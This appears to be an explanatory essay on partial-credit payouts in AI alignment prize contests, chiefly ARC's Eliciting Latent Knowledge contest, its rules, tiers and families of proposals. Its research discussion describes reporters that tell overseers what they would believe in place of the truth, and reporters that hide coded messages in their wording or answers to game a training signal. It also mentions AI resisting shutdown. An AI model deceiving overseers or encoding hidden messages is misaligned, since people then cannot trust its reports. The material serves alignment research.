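# Partial-credit payouts for alignment prizes that no entry fully solves

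## Why prizes for unsolved problems end up paying for part of an answer

An alignment prize is a contest that pays for research on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Some of these contests set an engineering task with a score. Others ask for essays or proposed training methods that address a conceptual problem nobody yet knows how to solve, including the organizers. A funder who runs the second kind should expect that no entry will solve the problem, and so has to decide what an entry that falls short is worth. Payment for such an entry is called partial credit.

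The Alignment Research Center faced that decision in early 2022. It had offered prizes for ideas on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem, and paid $274,000.

### Threshold prizes, ranked prizes and discretionary awards

Itad's *Ideas to Impact Literature review* (2019) describes an innovation inducement prize as rewarding whoever can "first or most effectively" meet a predefined challenge. This covers both threshold prizes, which go only to an entry that meets a fixed standard, and ranked prizes, which go to the best entries received, even if none is good. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) draws the same distinction and warns that best-entry contests are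 likely to need more complex and more subjective judging. Alignment contests often use a looser arrangement, the discretionary award, in which the judges read the entries and then decide whom to pay and how much, within limits announced beforehand.

Suppose a foundation offers $100,000 for a method that guarantees an AI system will let its operators switch it off, however capable it becomes. Twelve entries arrive, and none provides the guarantee. Entry A works for a simplified system but not in general. Entry B fails in a way that rules out a family of similar methods. Entry C clearly explains an idea the judges already had. The other nine are confused.

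Under threshold rules, the foundation pays nothing. Under ranked rules, with prizes of $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, it pays A, B and C a total of $100,000, and would have paid the same if all twelve entries had been confused. Under discretionary rules, the judges might award A $20,000, B $15,000 and C nothing, leaving the rest unspent. Another panel judging the same entries might give C $5,000 for promise and B nothing.

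Threshold rules can also produce partial credit if the organizers set the standard below a full solution. The Alignment Research Center did this for ELK. It offered money for any proposal that answered all the objections the center had listed so far, and it kept a good deal of discretion.

### Why no test settles the matter

Prizes have worked best where anyone can see whether an entry succeeds, as when an aircraft must fly a set course. In a quick 2022 study of whether to fund a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities observed that successful inducement prizes have often dealt with engineering problems that have a clear "victory state". Its author spent about 16 hours on the study and called the result very preliminary. Mathematics has no physical test, but mathematicians agree on what a proof is, so judges can assess entries nearly as well.

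Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research is judged by whether a number goes up. Ordinary science, in which he includes mathematics, has experiments and formal checks. People evaluate conceptual research, for which his standard example is philosophy, mainly by thinking about it, and he judges humanity's record of reaching consensus that way to be much weaker. He places a lot of alignment research in the ordinary-science group, but the problems that conceptual prizes pose mostly fall outside that group.

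*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why proposals for the systems that matter most can't be tested by building the system and watching it. Nobody can safely deploy a very capable AI to find out whether it takes harmful actions. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply. They have no clear criteria for this judgement, and on some questions of this sort human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper is about handing alignment research over to AI agents, but it says explicitly that work by human researchers suffers from the same undetected errors.

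Formal proof helps only in some cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that, for AI systems general enough to run any program, no procedure can always decide whether the system has a given non-trivial alignment property across all its possible inputs. The paper also grants that restricted systems and narrow properties may still be easy to check.

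This difficulty affects only some alignment questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. A funder could run an ordinary ranked contest on any of them, as long as everyone remembered that the score was a proxy. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, a forum essay, rightly points out that other fields also struggle to verify the value of their work. This suggests that prize judges face a sharper form of a problem familiar to any grant panel.

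### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents ELK through a story about a diamond in a vault. The vault's sensors and machinery are too complicated for the owner to run, so an AI system runs them. At the core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many such sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. A video of the diamond on its pedestal looks just as good if the actions have swapped the diamond for a fake or let a thief put a picture in front of the camera.

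To predict that misleading video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by adding a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened.

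Two different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator gives answers that match what the predictor has inferred. The human simulator gives the answers that a person watching the video would believe. In simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers, and nothing in the training data favors the direct translator, which is the one people want. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the data favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, which is the case the owner needed a reporter for. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes".

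Christiano and colleagues examine proposed fixes through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives wrong answers. In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label what really happened. This catches the original human simulator, because the operator knows about tricks the onlookers missed. The breaker replies with a better simulator that reasons about the video as well as it can using everything humans understand. It does as well as the direct translator throughout training but still misses an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

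The builder has lost that round, but the breaker had to find a stronger counterexample because the old one no longer worked. This kind of progress is real and fairly easy to recognize, which makes partial credit for ELK conceivable.

A single counterexample refutes a proposal, and a reader who understands the problem can check it, but no comparable observation establishes that a proposal works. Christiano and colleagues aim for a training method for which they can't think of any counterexample despite trying hard. Whether a proposal meets that standard depends as much on the search for counterexamples as on the method, so one that survives until the contest closes may fail a week later. They would consider a surviving proposal ready for practical testing but still far from proven.

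A proposal also fails if a breaker can describe any possible situation where it doesn't work, however unlikely, because the aim is a method that holds up in the worst case. Proposals that might work on most systems people actually build therefore count as failures, along with proposals of no value. A funder who pays only for solutions pays nothing for either.

### What a funder may want besides a solution

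A prize contest that ends without a solution has plainly failed only if its purpose was to solve one well-defined problem. The *Literature review of innovation prizes and their use* (2010) reports a classification by the consultancy McKinsey that separates such prizes from those meant to bring a broad range of promising ideas to light and those meant to build a community around a problem.

By their organizers' own account, alignment contests have been quite unlike that first type. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post that announced the contest, told entrants they did not need to solve the problem in full. It said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so the organizers were not trying to reward only ideas that were new to them. They also wanted new ideas, since they believed they had explored a small fraction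 of the possible training methods. Christiano and colleagues had hoped that 2022 would bring either progress towards a solution or "a clear sense of why the problem is hard", and a record of failed approaches would have provided the latter.

AI Alignment Awards, which announced two contests in 2022, was similarly open. One contest was about AI systems that learn unintended goals, and the other was about AI systems that might resist being shut down. The organizers hoped to find promising researchers, raise awareness of the problems, and make progress on them. They mainly targeted people who had never done alignment research, and they did not expect newcomers to produce a full solution. An entry on the shutdown problem could qualify by identifying a new difficulty.

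These aims favor different entries. A student who independently reaches an idea the judges already had has shown talent but contributed no new ideas, while a senior researcher who finds a new counterexample has advanced the research without bringing anyone new into the field. If the funder hasn't decided which aim it values more, the judges will have to decide for each entry. A prize may also be the wrong tool for some aims. Rethink Priorities pointed out that large salaries for alignment researchers buy nearly full-time work, whereas a contest might buy ten hours of optional attention.

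### Pay nothing, carry the money over, or pay for part

When the deadline passes without a solution, a funder can keep the money, hold it for a later round, or pay for the best entries.

The argument for paying only for a full solution is serious because it is the argument for having prizes at all. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) gives the standard case that a prize minimizes the funder's risk because the funder pays only for final success. The funder doesn't have to estimate what the research will cost or decide how to do it; the entrants know their own methods best and carry the risk. Partial credit gives up much of this advantage, because the funder again has to judge which unfinished work is promising, as a grant-maker does, but can't choose the people beforehand.

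All-or-nothing rules also protect entrants from a panel's tastes. Rethink Priorities advised that participants should know what a winning proposal requires, and that outsiders would not be persuaded to commit their time if winning depended on the approval of a few alignment researchers. It recommended problems where the answer is plainly "it worked" or "it didn't", and advised against an enormous prize for theory. A further worry in alignment is that judges who pay for promise are paying for what looks right to them. In ELK, training on what looks right to people fails to separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

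I find this persuasive wherever success is recognizable, and much less so elsewhere.

 

A guarantee to pay only for a full solution is worth having if someone can tell when the problem has been fully solved. Nobody can tell this for a problem like ELK, so a prize reserved for a full solution is either never paid or paid because a panel failed to find a counterexample. The panel still has to make a subjective judgement, and that judgement now decides the largest payment, where a mistake costs the most.

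Rethink Priorities thought that a big alignment prize that paid out little money would probably harm the reputation of a field that was not yet well established. Paying out too loosely can also hurt it. In the comments under the AI Alignment Awards announcement, the researcher Sam Bowman predicted that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. The organizers replied that they would also prefer precise criteria, all else equal, but that many core alignment problems were not yet specified well enough to allow them.

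Carrying the money over keeps the original promise and leaves the reward available to whoever eventually earns it. This suits mathematics prizes such as the Millennium Prize Problems, on offer since 2000, because a proof will be as easy to check in the thirtieth year as in the first. Waiting helps less when there is no test for a solution, because the next panel of judges will be no better at recognizing one unless the field has learned how in the meantime. Carrying the money over also only works if there is a next panel. According to its record on the forum LessWrong, the AI Alignment Prize drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds between 2017 and 2019, and the organizers' time was one of the bottlenecks. Entries fell even though the contest paid winners in every round. A contest that paid nobody would have only the growing pot to keep entrants interested.

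Paying for partial answers fits organizers' stated aims. If the purpose is to find people and collect ideas, the entries already contain much of what the funder wanted, and payment acknowledges this while the entrants are still engaged. However, judges will sometimes reward an error that none of them noticed, and the prospect of money for a partial answer may change how hard people work on a full one. The first problem is less serious when organizers can specify in advance a partial result that they know how to recognize. For ELK, one candidate was defeating all the known counterexamples, which a proposal could do without solving the problem.

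## Setting the lowest bar that earns money

The Alignment Research Center promised $5,000 for any training method that handled every counterexample the center had described so far, so that anyone trying to break the method would need a new counterexample.

### What the ELK rules offered

The announced prizes ran from $5,000 to $50,000. The $50,000 prize was for a proposal that the center's researchers had not considered and that they either found promising enough or needed a new idea to break. Prizes between those amounts could go to promising ideas they had already considered, proposals with new counterexamples, or work that clarified some aspect of the problem or interested them in some other way.

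Entrants could check a proposal against the $5,000 condition themselves, because the counterexamples were public. The $50,000 condition depended on what the judges had already thought of, which entrants could not look up. The announcement also did not explain how a "new idea" for breaking a proposal differs from a new counterexample, a distinction that could be worth $45,000 for an entry the judges had not considered.

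The center summarized its counterexamples as nine features that make ELK hard. It described them using Bayes nets, networks of variables where the probability of each variable depends on some of the others. The predictor has one such network, and the people overseeing it have another, which covers everything they can come to understand with limited AI help.

Most of the nine features block a fix that seems reasonable at first. Penalizing complicated reporters, for example, may favor the human simulator over the direct translator, because the human's network can be far simpler than the predictor's and the translation between the two can be very complex. Penalizing long computations may do the same, since translating can take arbitrarily long while simulating a person takes little computation. Another fix is to detect when the reporter computes what people will believe after it has computed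 the truth, but this fails if the reporter can predict the belief first.

Checking the vault again later doesn't help if the tampering has permanently replaced the camera feed with a convincing simulation, and neither does training on clumsy tampering if people can't recognize anything it has in common with the undetectable kind. The center also assumed that the predictor foresees some tampering that looks entirely innocent to people, and that the predictor's enormous network has a short description, just as a few physical laws can govern a simulation that takes a great deal of computation.

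A proposal had to work in a world with all nine features at once. The entrant could instead argue that some of the features were impossible or could not occur together.

### Paying for an entry that everyone knows is wrong

Under this rule, a judge first tries to break the proposal using the nine listed features. If that works, the proposal misses the bar. If it doesn't, but the judge breaks the proposal in some other way, the entrant earns $5,000 even though the method fails. The judges only have to decide whether their objection was already on the list, not whether a surviving proposal is right.

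In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, who had reviewed a draft of the ELK report, encouraged people to enter. He described the task as a single "move and counter-move" and told readers it was fine if their move failed like the ones before it. He worried that alignment theory has no natural feedback, so people can easily spend years on what he called "fake progress". He thought the center's worst-case standard helps because it lets its researchers reject many ideas quickly and gives them relatively clear goals.

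Karnofsky also wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers the center might hire. The $5,000 bar suits that purpose well, because an entrant usually has to understand all nine features to be wrong in a way that none of them covers. An employer benefits from knowing who has that understanding, even if the method is worthless.

However, this kind of bar measures progress against the list of counterexamples, which may represent the problem poorly. A proposal that forces the judges to find a tenth counterexample may have removed a real obstacle, or it may have shown that the organizers described the first nine incompletely.

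### The supporting rules

An entrant can defend a vague proposal against any list of objections by saying it was misread. The Alignment Research Center therefore asked for proposals precise enough that its researchers could see how to implement them. It accepted a broad idea if the entrant also gave one specific version of it or a new counterexample showing why the whole category fails. Entrants shared their proposals as documents with commenting turned on so that the judges could ask for clarification.

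The center limited what one person could gain by entering many times. Someone who sent in several proposals would receive at least the prize that the best one deserved, but perhaps not much more. Five proposals that each barely cleared the bar might therefore earn about $5,000 in total instead of $25,000. People then had little reason to split one idea into several entries, but they could still send in a second idea that might be better than the first.

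Entrants could also email an outline before writing it up. The center expected to reply with one of five answers, from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify", with intermediate answers for outlines unclear or probably off track. It warned that it might run out of time if too many people wrote. It also invited naive questions in public, and answering these can improve the bar as well as clarify it. For example, Karnofsky had asked why some very basic steps would not solve the problem. The center had assumed readers would see why, and it changed the report's text.

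The Alignment Research Center kept discretion over all awards and said its rules were not fully precise. It suspected that better training data alone could not solve ELK and that a method would have to look inside the model, so it announced that it would hold proposals relying only on the model's behavior to a higher standard. It could also post a counterexample during the contest, which later entries had to address. The center's *ELK prize results* also lists 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, below the announced minimum.

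### Scoring entries instead

The ELK bar depended on a list of reasons why methods fail, which the organizers had already spent a long time collecting. A funder without such a list can score entries against a rubric, a set of criteria with points attached.

A commenter under the AI Alignment Awards announcement quoted a scoring rubric from the official rules. The organizers replied that they had posted an old version by mistake and had since replaced it, so the rubric reflects their earlier thinking about the bar, not how they judged. It gave 25% of the score for understanding a core problem, 50% for the "ability to articulate" how the proposal addresses a problem or otherwise advances the field, and 25% for the same ability applied to the proposal's limitations. About ten undergraduate and graduate students would grade the essays without knowing who wrote them. An essay that scored 85 or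 more would go on to senior judges and earn at least $1,000, until those payments reached $500,000 in total.

The lowest score that earned money was 85 out of 100. Half the points were for addressing the problem and half were for understanding and limitations, so an essay with full marks in one half still needed 35 points in the other. The points for understanding and limitations did not measure the proposal's quality, and even the points for addressing the problem, read literally, were for explaining how a proposal helps.

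One researcher who had worked on corrigibility, the design of AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, complained in the comments that this was an essay contest and that calling it a research contest might offend researchers. He was reacting partly to the 500-word limit on the contest's website. The organizers answered that they would often ask promising entrants for something longer, and that a short first stage would save people from having to formalize ideas or run experiments before getting feedback. This is sensible, but it makes clear writing even more valuable at the stage where most entrants drop out.

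Points don't have to work this way. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for finding tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence that contained a typo, and larger models more often "corrected" it. Entrants submitted a dataset of at least 300 examples, which the organizers ran on several families of models. The rubric set a minimum for each criterion:

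| Criterion | Minimum for acceptance | Condition for the grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Performance falls fairly steadily with size | A clear fall at every step |
| Generality | Some public and some private models show it | All the models tested show it |
| Importance | A fairly convincing case that the behavior would harm someone or reveals where models fail | A very convincing case, with major implications for research or deployment |
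| Novelty | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and informative about language models |
| Coverage | Examples span different subcategories and phrasings | Examples span almost all the important ones |
| Reproducibility | A weaker trend appears when someone rebuilds the task from its description | An equal or stronger trend appears |

To win even the lowest prize, $5,000, an entry had to meet every condition in the middle column. An eloquent case for importance could not make up for a flat trend, as it could if points were added up. Reviewers also scored each entry from 1 to 5 on six similar dimensions, and the organizers used those reviews to decide the prizes.

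Anyone with access to the models can check the strength and generality of a trend, but importance is still a matter of opinion. McKenzie and colleagues paid 11 third prizes and nothing higher, largely because many tasks that showed the trend did not demonstrate serious enough consequences in the real world. A measured trend also may not hold beyond the models used to measure it. When results arrived for PaLM, a Google model series that had not been part of the contest, performance on several winning tasks fell with size and then rose again at the largest sizes.

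A conceptual prize can also apply some of this discipline by requiring a working example. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* (2026), which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, pays for papers that improve understanding of how to solve the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Each paper must come with code that runs in the main competition. Judges score each paper from 0 to 5 in six equally weighted categories: accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. A paper that scores above 4.5 may receive a share of $375,000, at the host's discretion.

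The organizers state that a paper is eligible even if its code doesn't score highly. But if the paper's score is an average and judges give whole marks, a paper needs at least 28 of the 30 available points to win, including at least 3 for accuracy. A paper with a good theory therefore can't win from this pool if its code solves very little. A rule-writer would probably want to know that before publishing the cutoff.

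### One invented entry under both bars

Suppose an entrant called Dana proposes to penalize the ELK reporter for every second it spends computing. The list seems to rule this out, because simulating a person takes little computation and translating takes a lot. But this objection depends on the assumption that the people questioning the reporter can't think of questions that require a lot of computation from the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center added that it could not rule out an entrant finding a trick for producing such questions.

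Dana thinks she has one. Along with every question about the diamond, the questioner gives the reporter a very long number and asks for its two prime factors. The questioner made the number by multiplying two primes and so can check the answer immediately. The human simulator now needs an enormous amount of computation.

Unfortunately, the direct translator also has to factor the number. Let *s* be the time it takes to simulate a person, *t* the time to translate, and *f* the time to factor the number. The penalty used to compare *s* with *t*, and now it compares *s* + *f* with *t* + *f*. If *s* is smaller than *t*, then *s* + *f* is smaller than *t* + *f*, so training still favors the human simulator.

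Dana can argue that she has earned the $5,000 because one of the nine features no longer holds as written, and because the judges needed a point that wasn't on the list, that both reporters have to do the factoring. A judge can reply that the list already included an arbitrarily large gap between the computation needed to simulate and the computation needed to translate, and that her trick doesn't change this gap. The judge has the better argument, but a less attentive judge might well pay her. If the organizers had written only the sentence about hard questions, Dana would have been right.

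A list fails in this way when the bar gives entrants an incentive to work on the wording of an objection without touching the reason for it, as Dana did. As a good defense against this, the center advised anyone proposing a penalty to have at least one concrete case with all nine features where they could confirm that the penalty favors the direct translator. Dana could not have produced that case, because the sum comes out wrong every time. A funder copying the center's rules should consider making this advice a condition.

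Under the early AI Alignment Awards weights, the same entry gets 23 of 25 for understanding because Dana explains the two reporters clearly. She gets 21 of 25 for limitations because she admits that factoring would slow down training and that the questioner needs a supply of large primes. A student grader who doesn't notice the flaw gives her 42 of 50 for addressing the problem, which brings her total to 86 and earns her at least $1,000. A grader who does notice it might give her 15, for a total of 59 and no money.

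Suppose another entrant's method is a real advance but is badly explained, so it gets 14 points for understanding and 10 for limitations. Even with all 50 points for addressing the problem, it totals 74 and fails, whereas Dana's worthless method passes if one grader is careless.

The points for limitations don't fix this. If Dana discovers the flaw herself and reports it, she can gain at most 4 more points for limitations but could lose 27 of her points for addressing the problem. The rubric therefore gives her a reason to mention small weaknesses and leave out the one that matters. Under the ELK rules, a new counterexample to her own idea could have earned money.

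When a problem has many known objections, the list is the better lowest bar because it gives the judge a specific question to answer, but it demands far more of entrants. Karnofsky expected most people who tried the ELK contest to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules, and he thought some readers would find the report totally incomprehensible. Organizers who mainly want to hear from newcomers may therefore accept the looser judging of a rubric. They can still avoid its worst effects by setting a minimum for substance, so that good prose can't make up for a broken method.

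### Questions to answer before launch

A rule-writer who has chosen a bar should be able to answer these questions before anyone enters.

- **What happens when the judges apply the bar to proposals that already exist?** The Alignment Research Center announced the contest with awards to four earlier proposals, of $5,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Entrants could see real cases on both sides of the $5,000 line. Trying out old proposals also shows the organizers where their own judges disagree, while changing the wording is still free.

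- **What is the cheapest worthless entry that would pass?** In the Inverse Scaling Prize, a list of true-or-false questions with the answers switched would almost certainly have produced the required trend, so the organizers had crowd workers check the labels. They also found that one of their scoring methods could show a false trend if an entrant compared two unrelated tasks that improve at different speeds. They then asked anyone using that method for a strong justification, including control experiments.

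- **If an entrant claims that an objection is new, who decides, and by comparing it with what?** The answer should point to a dated text. It should also cover an objection that combines two old ones, since Dana's case turns on something very close to that.

- **How much would it cost if far more people cleared the bar than expected?** A promise of $5,000 for any qualifying proposal has no upper limit. If all 197 ELK proposals had come from different people and qualified, the Alignment Research Center would have owed at least $985,000. The early AI Alignment Awards rules avoided this with their $500,000 cap, though a cap means that somebody who meets the condition may get nothing for it.

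- **Will people who miss the bar find out why?** The Inverse Scaling Prize ran in two rounds, and entrants in the first received reviews and results from the private models in time to improve their work for the second. ARC Prize does not share its rubric evaluations. Feedback takes up the judges' time, but without it an entrant can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea.

- **Do all the published versions of the rules agree?** For a while, the AI Alignment Awards website and its official rules gave different word limits, different deadlines, different judges and different limits on the number of entries. The organizers corrected the document once a reader pointed out the discrepancies, and another reader then found one that they had missed.

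## Sorting entries into tiers: how the ELK judges divided $274,000

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, along with 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

### Where the money went

| Result | Number | Share of proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 32 | 16% | $250,000 |
| Honorable mention | 24 | 12% | $24,000 |
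| Nothing | 141 | 72% | $0 |

The mean prize was about $7,800, and 28% of the proposals earned something, counting one proposal per award. The Alignment Research Center paid people with several proposals mainly for their best one, so the share of people who earned something was probably higher. LessWrong's entry on alignment prizes mentions the 32 winners and the $274,000 but not the honorable mentions. Dividing $274,000 by 32 gives a mean prize of about $8,600, which is too high because the total includes the honorable mentions. Any listing that gives a $100,000 prize for the contest is also wrong, since the largest prize the center announced was $50,000.

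The 32 prizes would have cost $160,000 at the minimum of $5,000 each. The judges used the other $90,000 to distinguish between entries that had already qualified for a prize. One prize of $20,000 used $15,000 of this. If the judges awarded prizes only in multiples of $5,000, as they did in the first round, the remaining $75,000 could raise at most 15 other prizes above the minimum, so at least half of the prizes were exactly $5,000.

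The Alignment Research Center announced its first results while the contest was still open. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it had evaluated 30 proposals submitted by 25 people before January 14, and it awarded $70,000 to eight people. The list of winners has only seven different names. The center may have counted Jacob Hilton twice, since he appears once alone and once with Holly Mandel, or it may have counted Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the center's board.

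The early proposals averaged about $2,300 in prize money, counting those that won nothing, and the 167 later ones averaged about $1,100. The judges admitted that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, but they didn't say which half they judged more strictly. The gap may also reflect who entered, because people who already knew the ELK report well could submit within weeks.

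The final list of winners has only 29 entries for 32 prizes. It includes Karnofsky twice and omits Mandel and another first-round winner, Scott Viteri. One of the judges later said they had been inconsistent about listing people more than once. If the 32 prizes include any that Karnofsky couldn't accept, the mean prize actually paid was a little higher than $7,800.

Judges who have put a proposal in a tier may still have to decide whose idea it was. David Dalrymple received $5,000 for one of the four earlier proposals the center rewarded when it launched the contest. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds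 nothing if it comes first and half the idea's value if it comes second, an average of one quarter. Dalrymple therefore suggested that 25% of his prize, or $1,250, should go to Viteri, and he believed the center had done this.

### The line between $1,000 and $5,000

When the Alignment Research Center's judges explained individual decisions, they asked whether breaking a proposal required a substantive new assumption about the world. This test was more specific than whether the proposal handled every listed counterexample.

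The announced rules could be read in two ways. The Alignment Research Center had asked for a strategy where the breaker "would need to specify something new about the test case", and then told entrants that they only needed a strategy that requires a new counterexample. A test case describes how the world could be, including how the predictor represents it and how hard translation is. A breaker can sometimes defeat a strategy by thinking of a new bad reporter, without adding anything to the test case. Most people would still call this a new counterexample, and the judges paid $1,000 for proposals that failed in this way.

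This reading also settles the case of Dana, the hypothetical entrant who made the reporter factor large numbers. Her judge had to point out something that wasn't on the list but didn't have to assume anything new about the world.

#### Rewarding varied answers

The direct translator, unlike the human simulator, gives different answers when two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one. Some entrants proposed using this difference by rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

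The judges broke this with a reporter that treats the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the video would think there was a 10% chance that the diamond was gone. The reporter computes that figure, as the human simulator would, then uses some digits from the predictor's state to answer "no" at random one time in ten. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but have no connection with where the diamond is.

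When human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, this random version of it is too. The center had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received honorable mentions.

#### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Random answers shouldn't be very useful, so many entrants proposed training a second AI model to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the answers helped. In the most common version, the second model had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers the predictor computes as it runs. If the second model has limited computing power, it can't easily work backwards from a random answer to the activations that produced it.

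A reporter can still earn the reward without answering truthfully, by hiding messages in its answers. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit. Twenty such choices can carry any one of about a million messages.

The reporter can also use questions whose answers people don't know. Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions of this kind, each with a 90% chance that the true answer is "yes". The true answers carry about 47 bits in total, because each is fairly predictable. If the reporter ignores the truth and uses each "yes" or "no" as one bit of a code, it can send 100 bits, so training for usefulness would favor the code.

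The judges thought these channels were essentially always available, so using them required no substantive new assumption. Proposals that failed in this way received $1,000.

#### Repairing the second proposal

Other entrants anticipated the hidden messages. Some removed variations in wording or allowed only a few possible answers. Many also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that a reporter couldn't answer each uncertain question separately. A reporter that said the vault door had stayed shut all night couldn't also say that someone had walked through it at midnight.

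To send a message under these rules, the reporter has to choose an entire possible world that fits the video and encode the message in that choice. This may take an impractical amount of computation, so the judges had to assume a world in which doing so is easy. Their simplest example was a world with facts unrelated to everything else, such as events on the dark side of the moon. The reporter could give any answer about those facts without contradicting itself.

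Entrants could fix that example by leaving out irrelevant questions. But when someone may have tampered with the camera, the video doesn't settle many relevant facts, including whether anyone did. The reporter could also use its answer to that question as part of the code. The judges considered this a substantive additional assumption and awarded prizes to the repaired proposals.

The repair was thus worth at least $4,000. That was arguably fair, because the simple version fails in any world where sentences can be reworded, while the repaired version might succeed in some worlds with all nine listed features. But the judges' explanation leaves some doubt about how large the additional assumption was. They wrote that cases of tampering necessarily leave many facts undetermined, so the assumption is mainly that a reporter can encode messages in those facts with little computation. Nobody had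 measured how much computation that takes.

### When is an assumption already on the list?

In a second group of honorable mentions, entrants proposed penalizing any reporter that could easily be adapted to predict other things that people do. The human simulator has to contain some description of how people think, so it should be useful for such predictions. The judges replied with the counterexample of a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that no other model can reuse them.

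One commenter objected that strong scrambling takes an extraordinary amount of computation. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes. A judge answered that this didn't matter for the contest. Let *s* and *t* again be the amounts of computation needed to simulate a person and to translate, and let *k* be the number by which scrambling multiplies *s*. The listed features already allow *t* to be any number of times larger than *s*, so for any fixed *k*, there is a possible world where *ks* is still less than *t* and training favors the scrambled simulator.

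The commenter accepted that this defeated the proposal under the contest's rules, but still expected such methods to succeed in practice. Both positions are reasonable, because a feature that allows an arbitrarily large gap can make up for almost any extra resources a reporter needs. The existing list can therefore defeat a proposal even when the reporter that does so would be wildly impractical to build today.

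### The other families of proposals

The center grouped most of the submissions into families. The last column counts the entries it named in its list of prizewinners.

| Strategy | What breaks it | Award | Entries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward varied answers | Random answers | Honorable mention for the best | 0 |
| Penalize reporters that help predict people | A scrambled human simulator | Honorable mention | 0 |
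| Reward answers that help another AI | Messages hidden in wording or, after repairs, in the choice of a possible world | Honorable mention, or a prize after repairs | 16 |
| Penalize sudden changes in answers | A predictor whose own representation changes suddenly | Prize | 1 |
| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | Cases where people's beliefs take fewer activations to work out than the truth | Prize | 6 |
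| Compress the predictor's state first | A compression based on what people would believe | Prize | 2 |
| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state | A reporter that treats the alteration as a coded instruction | Prize | 1 |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors | A new way of predicting that appears partway through | Prize | 3 |

The only named entry that proposed penalizing sudden changes came from Sam Marks, who had received $20,000 in the first round, presumably for this idea. A robber could put a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt, at about two thousandths of a second, the screen goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts, then switches to reporting it safe on the tenth. The direct translator gives much the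 same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost nothing about the robbery has changed.

Training could penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. The judges' counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change a lot too, and the penalty could favor the human simulator. The counterexample relies on a new claim about how a predictor might store information, so the proposal is a much clearer case for a prize than the repaired hidden-message proposals.

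The strategy of training a series of reporters failed for a similar reason. The hope was that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions about a very simple predictor, and that each slightly stronger predictor needs only a small update to its reporter. The judges imagined a predictor that starts to use a second way of representing the world alongside the first, giving it very little weight at first. The translator then needs a whole new section to handle the second representation, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. A gradual change in the predictor thus leads to a large jump in the complexity of the translator.

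The judges were less sure of their counterexample to compressing the predictor's state. In this proposal, a model discards as much of the state as it can while still being able to answer questions. The best possible compression would keep only distinctions that matter to people, and it could find these by simulating people. The most direct way to do this would require listing every possible world. The judges wrote that it wasn't clear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible, and that the proposal seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder. The proposal earned a prize because their counterexample relied on a faster method that might not exist.

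Some entries fell outside the main families. One idea, which the center discussed under "other proposals", separately from the strategies it had labelled as honorable mentions or prizes, was to reward answers that help a person predict future video. The human simulator does very well on this test, because its answers fit a world that works exactly as the person expects. The idea is similar to rewarding answers that help another AI, but a small difference in design could have a large effect.

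### The case the judges called ambiguous

The human simulator needs the predictor's information about what the camera shows, while the direct translator needs the intermediate results from which the predictor computed it. Several entrants tried to exploit this difference by penalizing a reporter for every activation it reads.

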